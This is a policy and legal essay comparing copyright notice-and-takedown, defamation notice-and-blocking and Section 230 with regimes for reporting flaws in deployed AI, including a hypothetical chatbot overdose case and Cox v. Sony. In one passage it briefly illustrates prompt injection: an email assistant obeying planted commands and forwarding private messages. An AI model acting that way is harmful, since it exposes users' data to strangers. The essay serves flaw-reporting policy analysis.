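# Notice and takedown regimes as a model for reporting flaws in deployed AI

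## What a flaw report is and what a reporting regime has to settle

Notice and takedown is a legal arrangement for dealing with unlawful material online. A company that stores users' content keeps its protection from liability if it removes an item promptly after receiving a proper complaint, or notice. United States copyright law has worked this way since 1998, and lawmakers have since written related rules for illegal content in the European Union and for intimate images. Software security developed a separate custom in which whoever finds a weakness tells the vendor first and the public later. Some vendors pay a reward for the report, called a bug bounty.

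People also find faults in artificial intelligence (AI) systems that are already in use, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or an assistant that obeys instructions a stranger has planted in a web page. Companies do not catch all of these faults with their own tools. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the production incidents. Yet outsiders often do not know where to send what they find, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed twelve reporting systems, puts AI flaw reporting decades behind software flaw reporting. The older regimes are an obvious place to look for a model, but how well they fit depends on what somebody is reporting.

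### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets an AI system violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other matters, whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. The wording comes from software security. *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines its subject in nearly the same way, except that the policy has to be a security policy.

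A vulnerability is narrower than a flaw because it is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened. Longpre and colleagues define hazard and vulnerability in the same words but assign the first term to safety engineers and the second to security professionals, so the distinction is partly a matter of professional habit.

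An email assistant that obeys commands in incoming mail can be made to forward a user's private messages to a stranger. When a researcher discovers this, the problem is a flaw, a vulnerability and a hazard. If a thief then exploits it, there is also an incident. A chatbot that encourages a user with an eating disorder to fast has a flaw that is also a hazard, but not a vulnerability, because no attacker is involved. If a shop restricts its customer service bot to questions about deliveries and the bot writes love poems on request, that is a flaw but not a vulnerability or a hazard.

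A flaw can exist in a system for months before it causes an incident. *The Vulnerability Identity Crisis*, by Empirical Security, calls a vulnerability a disposition, a philosophical term for a property that a thing has whether or not it ever shows. Glass, for example, is fragile even if it never breaks. The distinction between flaws and incidents has legal consequences. The EU AI Act's reporting duty, for instance, applies to a "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues read as covering mainly harm that has already occurred. A flaw found before it causes harm may therefore not trigger that duty.

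There is also disagreement about the standard for judging a model's behaviour. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. It proposes that the vendor set out that intent and scope in a model card, a document describing what a model is for and where it fails. The card gives both sides in a dispute a shared reference, but it also lets the developer decide what counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues observe that the French developer Mistral published a sparse card for a base model, one meant for others to build on, and that releasing a model on those terms excludes many reportable flaws. Counting implicit policies as well would stop developers from excluding flaws this way, but it would cause more argument about what everyone was supposed to understand. The choice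 of standard hardly matters for a wrong drug dose, but it could decide the case when a model is accused of political slant.

### A child's dose, ten times too high

In a hypothetical case, parents ask a company's public chatbot, in one particular language, how much of a medicine to give a child. In about 3 of every 100 such conversations, the chatbot names a dose ten times too high. Two rival companies' models do the same.

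Published tests make the parts of this believable, though none establishes the figure of 3 in 100. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) put three antibiotic dosing questions to six freely available AI tools between July and September 2025; two of the three patients were children. Each of six investigators also gave one tool the same questions three times, in fresh browser sessions. The recommended daily dose varied between repetitions by 0% to 1000% of the lowest answer, so the highest dose was up to eleven times the lowest. These were hard hospital cases involving kidney failure, on which experts often give ranges, and the models are now more than a year old. The study is good evidence that the same question can produce very different doses, but weak evidence about how often this would happen with a parent's simple question.

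The evidence on language is thinner. Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, wrote 60 children's cases, half of them containing a medication error, and asked four tools to find the errors in English and in Arabic. GPT-5 caught 90% of the errors in English and 83.3% in Arabic, a difference of two cases out of 30, and the older GPT-4o did better in Arabic than in English. These results make a fault confined to one language plausible, but they do not show a general rule. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) helps explain why children are the clearest case, noting that their doses depend on weight, age and maturity and that they are too young to question a wrong one.

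The flaw in the example chatbot is a hazard. It is hard to call the flaw a vulnerability, since no attacker is needed for it to cause harm. A child swallowing the overdose would be an incident.

If a pharmacist notices the mistake before it causes harm, experts disagree on whether it counts as an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reserves "incident" for actual harm and places near misses under hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts a near miss as an incident, as does the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. Two organisations could therefore file the pharmacist's report under different headings, or one could decline it.

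Counting incidents is no easier, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) describes the AI Incident Database's partial answer, which is to treat a repeat with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a "variant" of the known incident. Under that rule, a hundred overdoses caused by the same error in one chatbot are variants of a single incident, while an overdose caused by a rival's model is a new incident, even if both models learned the error from the same bad web page. Someone who counts flaws instead of incidents would report the shared error as one flaw to each company whose model has it.

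### Why a behaviour is harder to report than an item

Takedown rules are designed for complaints about material at a specific location. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a copyright notice has to identify the infringing material and give the service enough information to find it. The EU's Digital Services Act, whose text appears in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, is stricter and requires the exact electronic location, such as the web address. The chatbot's dosing error has no such location. A parent can send a screenshot of one conversation, but deleting that conversation would leave the chatbot just as likely to repeat the error to the next parent.

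The error also appears in only 3% of conversations, so the recipient of a report may fail to reproduce it. Suppose an employee doing triage (sorting incoming reports by validity and urgency) tries the parent's question ten times. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all ten answers are free of the error is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%, so even an honest and fairly careful employee will usually close a true report as "could not reproduce". The employee would need to try the question 99 times to bring the chance of missing the error below 5%. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that reports about a model's outputs state how often the relevant prompts produce the bad output. That frequency can still be disputed, because three wrong answers in 100 trials are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with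 a true rate from roughly 0.6% to 8.5%.

People also expect some errors from a machine learning system. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A complaint that it let one message through is of little use, but a method for reliably getting past it is worth reporting. At the other end of the scale, they place outputs that a developer would find unacceptable even once. Someone has to decide where on that scale a given error belongs. Copyright law doesn't require this judgment for a pirated film, because one copy is enough for a notice.

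The behaviour may also be lawful. A notice under the Digital Services Act has to explain why the sender considers the information illegal. Advice to take ten times the correct dose is dangerous, but stating a wrong number is not automatically an offence, so a regime that acts only on illegal content could leave the flaw uncorrected.

Longpre and Appel use the word "transferable" for flaws that, if present in one general-purpose system, are often present in similar ones. Copies of a film also turn up on several websites, but anyone can find them by searching. A flaw in a competitor's model comes to light only when somebody tests for it, and a parent who has used one chatbot has no reason to test the others.

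The last difference, and possibly the largest, is repair. A hosting company can resolve a complaint by deleting the file, at least for that copy. A developer can retrain the model, change the instructions that accompany every conversation, or add a filter. Each has side effects. A filter that blocks all questions about children's medicine in the affected language removes the 97 other answers along with the 3 bad ones. Cattell and colleagues add that users generally cannot see which version of a model they are using, and that a problem solved in one version may return in a later one. The person who reported the dose can therefore find it hard to tell whether the developer has fixed the flaw or the model has just happened to answer correctly.

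### The questions every regime has to answer

Whatever the field, a reporting regime has to settle the same eight matters. AI makes some of them harder.

1. Who may report? In copyright, only the owner of the work or an authorised agent can send a notice, so a person who appears in a photograph but did not take it usually cannot. A drug-dose flaw has no owner. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, favour wide access because different people hold different pieces of the story; the US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.
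2. What does a valid report contain? Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the route by which the user reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location. Reporters want a short form. A worried parent may know none of this beyond the name of the app.
3. Who must act? The developer builds the model and the deployer offers it to users in a product. They may be two companies, and only one of them can retrain.
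4. By when? Acknowledging a report, confirming it, repairing the flaw and telling the public could each have a separate date. Deleting a file takes a moment, while retraining does not.
5. Who is protected, and from what? The company may fear lawsuits over the flaw. The reporter may fear a lawsuit, or a banned account, over the testing.
6. Who can appeal? In copyright the person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, a formal objection asking for its return. A model's answer has no such poster. The disappointed party is more likely to be the reporter whose finding the company has rejected, and Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to hear that complaint.
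7. How does the regime deter false reports? Copyright law makes senders liable for knowing misrepresentation. With a model, a report can mislead without containing a single false statement, if the reporter shows twenty bad answers and leaves out the two thousand good ones.
8. Who checks compliance? Anyone can see whether a web page is gone. Checking a repaired model means testing it again, many times, and then again after the next update.

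The answers constrain one another. Anonymity encourages nervous reporters, but makes it difficult to hold a sender liable for lying. Wei and Heim describe a wider conflict between learning from failures and holding companies to account for them. A company that is fined over a report it volunteered to a regulator will volunteer fewer reports. Wei and Heim found that systems serving both purposes are rare in practice, and suggest that pursuing both may require separate systems.

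### Two opposite meanings of "safe harbor"

The fifth question, about protection, involves a term that can be confusing. In copyright law, a "safe harbor" protects the company that receives the notices, so "intermediary safe harbor" is a clearer name. The U.S. Copyright Office describes it as a limit on the money a service can owe for its users' infringement, in exchange for cooperating with copyright owners and meeting certain other conditions. Compliance is technically voluntary. A service that ignores a notice breaks no order, but it gives up the protection and risks liability in court.

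When AI researchers call for a safe harbor, they mean protection for the person who sends the report. Longpre and Appel want companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers unless there is evidence that the tester broke the company's published rules for research. A company can offer a version of this researcher safe harbor by changing its terms, without the legislation that an intermediary safe harbor requires. However, the company's promise does not bind a prosecutor or anyone else with a claim.

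An intermediary safe harbor protects a company from liability in exchange for acting on notices, so it motivates the company only as far as the company would otherwise face a serious claim. Copyright owners can sue for damages, which makes the protection worth having. The safe harbor also covers what users do, while an AI flaw such as a wrong dose comes from the company's own model. Legislators who wanted to copy the arrangement for AI flaws would first have to establish that companies face liability for them.

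A researcher safe harbor can affect whether a flaw report gets written, but it does nothing to make a company fix the flaw. Longpre and Appel warn that terms of service may forbid "automatic data collection", and carefully measuring an error that appears in 3 out of 100 conversations requires hundreds of conversations, which few people will type by hand.

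## Copyright notice and takedown in the United States

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, contains the intermediary safe harbor for copyright, and several other countries have adopted much of it. Online companies feared that courts would treat them as publishers of whatever their users posted, as copyright owners argued courts should. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) describes the law as a compromise that gave the companies the safe harbor and gave copyright owners a way to have material removed by letter instead of by lawsuit. Senator John Ashcroft added the users' right to object at the last minute.

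### Who gets the protection

The statute (GovInfo, *Title 17—Copyrights*) protects four activities: carrying data across a network, keeping temporary copies to speed up access, storing material at a user's direction, and linking to material, as search engines do. Each has its own conditions, so a company can qualify for protection for one activity but not another. Takedown does not apply to a company that only carries data, because the file has already passed through its network by the time anyone complains.

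A host, meaning a company that stores users' material, has the most duties. It must name an agent to receive notices, then post the agent's contact details on its website and register them in the Copyright Office's public directory, so that people know where to report infringement. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also remove an infringing item promptly once it knows about it, whether from a notice or from facts that made the infringement obvious.

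All four kinds of service must also adopt a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", tell their customers about it and reasonably implement it. Congress did not define "repeat infringer" or "appropriate circumstances", so companies have decided for themselves how many strikes lead to closure.

A host does not have to monitor its service to keep the statute's protection. According to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, courts have concluded that only knowledge of specific infringing items triggers the duty to remove. A host with a general suspicion that users are uploading pirated films can wait for notices about particular ones. When the owner of a library of classic Latin American films sued YouTube over unauthorised uploads, the court likewise declined to make the platform search for copies. Mondaq's *YouTube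 Safe Harbors and the Future of Platform Liability* treats this result as typical.

### From notice to restoration

A photographer who finds her picture on a stranger's blog can send a notice to the blog's host, and the blogger can respond with a counter-notice. Both must be signed, but their other legal requirements differ.

| | Photographer's notice | Blogger's counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | The copyrighted work, the infringing material and enough information to find it | The removed material and its former location |
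| Contact details | Enough for the host to reach the sender | Name, address and telephone number |
| Good-faith belief | The owner, the owner's agent or the law has not authorised the use | The host removed the material because of a mistake or misidentification |
| Under penalty of perjury | The sender may act for the copyright owner | The good-faith belief in a mistake |
| Exposure to a lawsuit | Nothing required | Consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court and acceptance of legal papers |

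The photographer must state that her notice is accurate, but she swears under penalty of perjury only that she has authority to act on the copyright. To contest the removal, the blogger must swear to a good-faith belief that the material was removed by mistake or misidentification, and must disclose a home address to the photographer.

An incomplete notice does not count as giving the host knowledge. But if the notice identifies the work, the material and the sender and lacks only something like the good-faith statement, the host has to try to contact the sender or otherwise help to complete it. Many AI flaw reports will leave out something the developer needs, and a similar rule would stop developers from rejecting them just because they are incomplete.

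A host that receives a valid notice must act "expeditiously", but Congress didn't specify a number of hours. Some of the large services that Urban and colleagues interviewed now use automated systems to answer most requests within minutes. Because the word is vague, the same rule can apply to a small forum and a search engine, but nobody knows exactly when a host is late until a court decides.

The blogger gets no hearing before the removal, but the host must promptly tell the blogger about it afterwards. If the blogger sends a counter-notice, the host forwards it to the photographer and restores the picture 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless she files a lawsuit first. A lawful picture can therefore stay offline for two to nearly three weeks after the counter-notice. A host that follows these steps is protected from claims by either party and never has to decide who is right.

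Under Section 512(f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing, or that a host removed it by mistake, owes damages and legal fees to those harmed by the misrepresentation. The word "knowingly" greatly limits this liability. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a federal appeals court held that senders must consider fair use (the rule that permits some unlicensed copying, for instance for criticism or parody) before sending a notice. But the court required only an honest belief that the material was infringing, so a careless sender who is sincerely wrong faces little risk of liability.

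### How often the notices are wrong

Urban and colleagues ran three studies. For the first, they surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. For the second, they randomly sampled 1,826 of the 108 million removal requests from May to October 2013 in Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. They and a team of law students checked each request by hand. For the third, they applied the same method to 1,732 requests about Google's image search.

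In the second study, 4.2% of the requests pointed to material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work. The British record industry's trade association was looking for songs by the singer Usher and reported a film called *The House of Usher*. An agent for the television company HBO, looking for copies of *Real Time with Bill Maher*, reported page 280 of the search results for "real estate agent". Nearly all the requests in this sample seem to have come from automated systems, which would explain such mistakes.

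The reviewers also found that 28.4% of the requests were of questionable validity. People usually quote this figure, but a questionable request may still be correct. In 10.6% of the sample, the allegedly infringing material was hard to locate, typically because the link led to a page listing many works. Another 7.3% involved a possible fair use defence. Google's web form had almost eliminated missing signatures and contact details, but trouble identifying the material was more common than in a 2006 study by Urban and Laura Quilter. A form for reporting AI flaws could likewise require a version number without making the description of the behaviour more accurate.

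Requests sent by people were flawed more often than automated ones. In the image search sample, where most senders were individuals and small businesses, 70.2% of requests raised serious questions about their validity. One person sent more than half of the requests in the sample, and all of hers were probably invalid. Excluding her requests, the share was 36.8%.

*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a critique on a Nova Southeastern University website, objects to news reports that almost 30% of all takedown requests are problematic. The objection is correct, because Google Web Search received 99.8% of the requests in the archive for those months, YouTube's notices were not in it, and Urban and colleagues warn against extending the figures to other services. The title also alludes to a gift from Google to one of the institutes behind the research. The researchers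 disclosed the gift and wrote that neither Google nor their other funder reviewed the methods or results before publication. The count may also be too low, because in 26% of cases the material had disappeared before anyone could check it, and the reviewers gave the sender the benefit of the doubt.

More recent evidence is scarce. An overview by CREATe, a copyright research centre, lists only five studies of notice accuracy from 2006 to 2021, including the one by Urban and colleagues, and seven on over-enforcement or abuse. The 2013 sample is still useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes that automated senders make, but it would be a poor estimate of how often they make them in 2026.

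### Why users rarely object

The services and copyright owners interviewed reported few counter-notices, even though a quarter or more of requests may be doubtful. Only one reported more than a handful a year, and many reported none, including large services that handle thousands of notices. One copyright owner had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices over two years and received seven counter-notices. Two concerned the owner's clerical errors. The other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites whose operators, the owner said, knew that nobody would sue them there.

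The law partly explains why the two samples of Google requests contained no counter-notices. The counter-notice procedure covers material that a host stores for a subscriber, so the operator of a website removed from search results has no statutory right to use it. The samples are therefore weak evidence about how users of hosting services behave. The interviews are better evidence. Several services said that users know little copyright law and find the notices frightening. One described cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands had sent copyright complaints about their former wives' pictures to try to get the women's current addresses.

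Hosts have little reason to contest notices on their users' behalf. A court can award up to $150,000 per infringed work, while a host that removes a lawful item will almost never pay anything. Four services told Urban and colleagues that they removed everything they received a notice about. Another, which has a board to review difficult cases, described each refusal as "betting the company". Some services did challenge bad notices, because they depended on their users' goodwill and cared about free expression. Most of these services had loyal communities and received a manageable number of notices.

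Urban and colleagues propose requiring senders to swear that their whole claim is accurate, eliminating the ten-day wait, and making it easier for victims of bogus notices to recover damages. They would also send every notice to a central archive, because very few companies now publish their notices and outsiders cannot check the system.

### What copyright owners say

Copyright owners complain of different failures. They told Urban and colleagues that notices are fundamental to their enforcement but inadequate against large-scale infringement. Each notice covers particular copies, so a user can upload the same work again the next day. Piracy sites outside the United States may ignore notices. Removal also has to be fast, because a leaked film spreads quickly. As one respondent said, "once it is out it is out." Some owners want "staydown", which would require a host that has removed a work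 to keep new copies from appearing. A few large services voluntarily do something like this with filters, but smaller ones said they could not afford it and worried about blocking lawful uses.

The U.S. Copyright Office largely sided with copyright owners in its 2020 study of section 512. It concluded that the balance Congress had intended was askew, and criticised, among other things, how narrowly courts had read the rules on what a service knows about infringement, but it recommended adjusting the law instead of replacing it. The Office worked mainly from written submissions and public roundtables, so its study is better evidence of what each side wanted than of how often notices are wrong.

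Both sets of complaints can be true. A system may remove too many lawful items and still leave most piracy in place, because the two problems involve different senders, sites and users. None of the parties Urban and colleagues interviewed wanted to do without notice and takedown.

### Cox v. Sony

Services accept these burdens because they fear liability without the safe harbor. On 25 March 2026, the US Supreme Court removed much of that fear for one group of companies in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

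In 2013 and 2014, according to Ochoa, Sony and other record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing music illegally. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy that began with polite warnings. Over those two years it closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A federal appeals court had held in an earlier case that Cox did not reasonably implement a repeat-infringer policy and so could not use the safe harbor. A jury then found Cox liable for its customers' infringement and awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total.

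The jury had relied on two theories. Vicarious liability requires the right and ability to control the infringer and a direct financial benefit from the infringement. The appeals court rejected this theory because customers paid Cox the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. Contributory infringement, as lower courts had understood it for more than 50 years, requires knowledge of the infringement and a material contribution to it. The appeals court agreed with the jury on this theory because Cox had kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

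All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, but knowledge alone is not enough. Sony had argued that Congress must have believed access providers could be liable, or it would not have protected them. Thomas replied that the DMCA only creates defences. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), this means the safe harbor provisions do not themselves impose obligations or liability.

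Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable, but on the narrower ground that a notice identified a connection and Cox could not tell who in a household, hospital or university residence had used it. She would still have allowed liability where a company knowingly and intentionally helps an infringer. She wrote that the majority's rule "dismantles the statutory incentive structure that Congress created" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable*, 2026). Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that under such a rule the safe harbor would not "do anything at all", according to Mass Law Blog.

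She seems to be right about access providers. Cox lost its immunity because it failed the repeat-infringer condition, but it still won. A rival that had enforced a strict policy for years would have gained nothing from it in this case. Plagiarism Today's *Supreme Court Rules for Cox, Weakens DMCA* (2026) also describes the safe harbor as very likely obsolete for access providers. Its author both files takedown notices and receives them for hundreds of websites.

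It is disputed whether the same is true of hosts. Mass Law Blog argues that the ruling removed the threat behind the entire DMCA, including the duty to answer takedown notices. Corwin (2026), in *No Safe Harbor SCOTUS Scuttles the DMCA*, similarly describes a "nullification" that will affect all future secondary liability cases. On this view, a host that ignores a notice has only known about infringement, which is no longer enough to make it liable.

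Ochoa disagrees because contributory infringement is only one of the claims a host faces. A host keeps the infringing file on its own servers, so some courts may treat it as a direct infringer, and it may also be vicariously liable. Neither claim requires intent, and the safe harbor protects against both. Lawyers who advise companies have mostly been cautious as well. Fenwick's *Knew It But Didn’t Stop It* warns that copyright owners may use a company's handling of notices as evidence of its intent. In Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, Suzanne Hengl of the law firm Baker Botts said she did not think the ruling was "a get-out-of-jail-free card" for ignoring takedown notices.

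Ochoa has the better argument for now, because the Court left direct and vicarious liability unchanged. But the host's remaining liability is uncertain. Vicarious liability still requires a direct financial benefit, and a host that charges a flat fee could make the argument that succeeded for Cox on appeal. Ochoa expects some courts to find such a benefit when a service depends on advertising. Courts have only begun to apply the decision. In April 2026 the Supreme Court sent a similar case, against the access provider Grande, back for reconsideration, and one lower court has already found grounds to distinguish *Cox*.

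### Immunity is worth what the liability would cost

A conditional immunity is worth only as much as the liability it removes. Suppose that handling notices costs a company $2 million a year, and that without the safe harbor it would face a 1% risk each year of a $1 billion verdict. Its expected annual loss would be $10 million, so complying is cheaper. If a court decision cuts the risk to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $1 million, and the company no longer has a financial reason to act on notices, even though the statute's conditions and the notices themselves are the same.

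The same calculation would apply if a law offered AI developers immunity for acting promptly on flaw reports. Congress wrote the copyright safe harbor into a statute in 1998, but the liability behind it rested on court decisions, since the Copyright Act did not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. The justices in *Cox* could therefore narrow that liability while leaving section 512 unchanged. A legislature using this model for AI would do better to define the liability in the same law, or to skip the immunity and impose a duty to respond to reports, with a penalty for breach.

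Liability also affects which mistakes a company makes. Hosts face large damages for leaving an item up and almost none for taking it down, so they remove too much. If a chatbot's developer had to pay for wrong doses but not for useless refusals, the cheapest response to a report like the one about children's medicine would be to refuse every question on the subject. Parents who would have received correct answers have even less chance of objecting than the blogger does, because nobody sends them a notice of removal.

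### Why a chatbot's answer is not stored material

An AI developer would have trouble claiming the protection of section 512 for what its model writes. The rule for hosts covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user" of material on the company's system. This fits a photograph that a blogger chooses and uploads. It is harder to apply to a chatbot's answer to a parent's question about medicine, because the model produces the answer and the parent doesn't know in advance what it will be.

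The protection applies to liability that arises from storage. A developer could argue that it covers a model's answers too, because the user directed the system by typing a prompt and the conversation is stored in the user's account. This argument has some force when a user uploads a pirated book to an assistant's file storage or publishes a conversation through a link, since the company is then storing something at the user's request. But an objection to an answer that the model composed concerns how the answer was produced, and deleting the saved copy would not resolve that objection.

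The other safe harbors do not fit much better. The rule for carrying data requires the company to transmit it "without modification of its content", and a model does not pass on existing text unchanged. A chatbot that links to a pirated film may qualify for that link under the rule for search engines, but the rule does not seem to cover the summary it writes beside the link. An AI company may well be a "service provider", which the statute defines broadly, but protection depends on what the company is doing at the time. These conclusions follow from the statute's wording, which a court could read more generously.

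Exempting developers from a duty to monitor is also harder to defend. A host cannot know what millions of strangers will upload, and checking all of it would be expensive and intrusive, whereas a developer has trained its own model and can test it before release. If a law copied section 512 in this respect, a developer could skip testing and wait for outsiders to find its model's flaws one at a time.

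Section 512 limits liability only for copyright infringement. It does not apply to a claim that a chatbot's answer was false or that somebody was hurt by relying on it.

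## Notices about false statements by chatbots

No statute like section 512 covers people whom a chatbot falsely calls criminals. In the United States, their usual claim is defamation, which covers false statements that damage a person's reputation. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), tentatively argued that defamation law could produce something close to notice and takedown. If a company is told that its model is making a specific false accusation and refuses to act, it could be liable when the model repeats the accusation. He calls this notice-and-blocking, because the company has to stop the model from writing the accusation again.

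### How a notice creates fault

US defamation law generally requires fault, and the degree required depends on who is suing. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to show only negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A company designing a chatbot does not know that the chatbot will generate a false claim that a particular radio host embezzled money, so a public figure could hardly ever prove actual malice the first time such a claim appears.

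A notice can make a company aware that its chatbot has made a false statement. In a blog post, *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh gives the example of R.R., a man about whom a chatbot invented a federal prosecution, with made-up quotations attributed to real publications. R.R. tells the company, and an employee searches for the quotations and finds that they do not exist. The company can then add the accusation to a table of assertions that its software checks before an answer reaches the user. Volokh argues that if the company does not do this "fairly promptly" and the chatbot repeats the accusation, the company is acting with knowledge or recklessness as to its falsehood. He thinks reasonable blocking should be enough to avoid liability for knowing defamation, even if some repetitions get through.

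He compares the company to a bookshop, which can be liable for a book it did not write once it learns that the book is libellous. He would not require the company to investigate a genuine dispute, such as when a chatbot accurately reports what a credible source said but the subject denies it. The duty would therefore mostly cover fabricated statements that an employee can easily check.

The proposal lacks much of what Congress put into section 512, including required contents for a notice and a counter-notice. A politician who was in fact convicted of a crime could demand that a chatbot stop mentioning the conviction. The company could safely refuse, because a true statement is not defamatory. But it might find it cheaper to comply than to check, as a host might under section 512.

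Other scholars doubt that many victims would win. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh reprints a review by Goldberg, a tort law expert who finds most of Volokh's analysis persuasive. Goldberg notes that a person who hears of a false answer from a friend usually doesn't know who else has seen it, and so will struggle to prove that it caused any loss. He expects prominent warnings to make judges and juries more sceptical of such claims, and thinks it more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much.

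In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh himself describes what may be the best argument for immunity, which is that a chatbot's answer can be a valuable first attempt at research that the user then checks. This is a better argument against liability for every error than against notice-and-blocking, since a researcher loses nothing when a company removes an accusation it knows to be false.

### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

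Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Unlike Section 512, it has no notice condition, so a website can ignore a complaint about a user's defamatory post and remain immune. If Section 230 also covered chatbots' answers, a notice to the developer would have no effect under defamation law.

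In *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, Volokh argues that Section 230 probably does not protect a company from liability for libels its chatbot composes. The statute's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Volokh argues that a company is at least partly responsible for an accusation if its model produced it from text containing none. He thinks this holds even if the model derives its words from other people's writing, because a blogger who copied each word of a libel from a different web page would still be responsible for it. He adds that the victim of a user's post can at least sue the user, whereas immunity for a chatbot would leave nobody to sue. He accepts that a company may be immune when its model accurately summarises somebody else's false claim.

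The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* takes the opposite view. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as a passive channel indifferent to content. The comparison with chatbots is weak because Twitter's algorithm delivered posts that users had written, and the Court decided the case under an anti-terrorism law, not Section 230.

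Recent decisions mostly favour Volokh's view. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the court treated wording that Meta's advertising tool had added to scammers' advertisements as Meta's own creation, although the plaintiffs lost for other reasons. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests one reading of the decision, in which Section 230 excludes a model's new text but still covers text it copies word for word. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that many of the first disputes over conversational AI do not involve Section 230. It is still unsettled whether Section 230 covers a summary that mixes a source's claims with the model's inventions.

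The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* proposes a compromise in which a provider would lose its protection from liability only if it received specific notice and unreasonably failed to act. The notice would have to identify the exact prompt and output. False claims that came from an existing source or that the user had asked for would not qualify. AI companies would then have an intermediary safe harbor much like the one in copyright law. Requiring the exact prompt is risky, however, because the next user will probably word the question differently.

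### The American cases

The first American case to reach judgment did not test Volokh's proposal, because the plaintiff had sent no notice. Tedone (2026) describes the case in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

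The court gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he could not recover damages. Warnings were very important to the first reason. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that ChatGPT told users it sometimes gave inaccurate information, and that Riehl admitted he had not believed the answer. Walters had also never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, which ruled out punitive damages under Georgia law.

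On fault, the court relied on OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce false answers. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the ruling implies that such efforts always rule out actual malice. If other courts adopted that rule, a company with a good general programme for reducing errors could ignore a letter about a particular false statement. General care is a sensible defence only until somebody points out the error.

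The conservative activist Robby Starbuck complained before he sued. He filed his first case in 2025, over a Meta chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, Meta settled by hiring him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, on terms that neither side disclosed. Because the case was settled, it produced no ruling for later plaintiffs to use.

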